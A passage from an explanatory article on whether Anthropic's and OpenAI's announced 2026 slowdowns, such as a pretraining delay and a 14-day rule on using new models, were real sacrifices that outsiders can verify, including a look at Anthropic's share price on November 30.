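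The delay was probably not a ploy to sell shares, because the company disclosed it among the risks before the sale and gave the flattering account only afterwards. Securities law may have influenced the timing, since it limits how companies can promote themselves while selling shares.

Amodei cites an earlier sacrifice that may have been larger. In October he wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. But a company can use an unreleased model in its own research, so a late release doesn't necessarily slow work on the next model.

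### Who can check?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still argues that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders have similar trouble verifying most of the sacrifices that AI companies say they made in 2026.

| Action | What the company gave up | What outsiders can check |
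|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause in August | About two weeks of one kind of training | Little, since the dates come from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | That it isn't on sale, but not whether it was ready |
| OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 | Little, if it had no plans to list that year | That it hasn't listed, but not what it had planned |
| Anthropic's late release of Mythos | Part of its lead, by Amodei's account | When it came out, but not when it was ready |
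| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least six weeks | The statement in its prospectus, but not its schedule |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model in some research | Nothing so far |

Under the 14-day rule, which Amodei announced in November as an experiment, Anthropic will delay using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. But better tools for understanding a model can also help researchers improve it, and Anthropic itself decides which kind of work it is doing. Tech Trenches criticizes this by quoting Amodei's own words from the same essay: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

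Embedded evaluators could settle some of this by reading the original schedule and checking who used each model. Letting them in is also a better signal than a pause, because a company with something to hide has more to lose from it than an honest one. Mowshowitz called this an excellent commitment, but says Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators' findings can also appeal to investors. METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, for example, could make the shares more attractive even though it alarms people worried about losing control of AI.

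### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, from $91.88 to $106.45. Critics could take this as proof that slowing down cost the company nothing, or that talking about danger attracts investors.

Investors had other reasons to buy that day. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on November 30, and funds that copy those indexes have to hold the shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* cites an estimate by the bank Berenberg that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of the stock in its first month. One analyst had also published a higher estimate of Anthropic's revenue. The delay had been in the prospectus for five weeks, so the price should already have reflected it.

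The shares were already volatile. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German market report, says they fell as low as $73.85 on November 25. By the last close before the essay, they had risen 24% from that low. Nobody can tell how much of the next day's rise, if any, was due to Amodei. Whether the delay was a real sacrifice depends on what he expected it to cost when he ordered it. That was some time before the prospectus came out on October 26, and Anthropic had no public share price yet.
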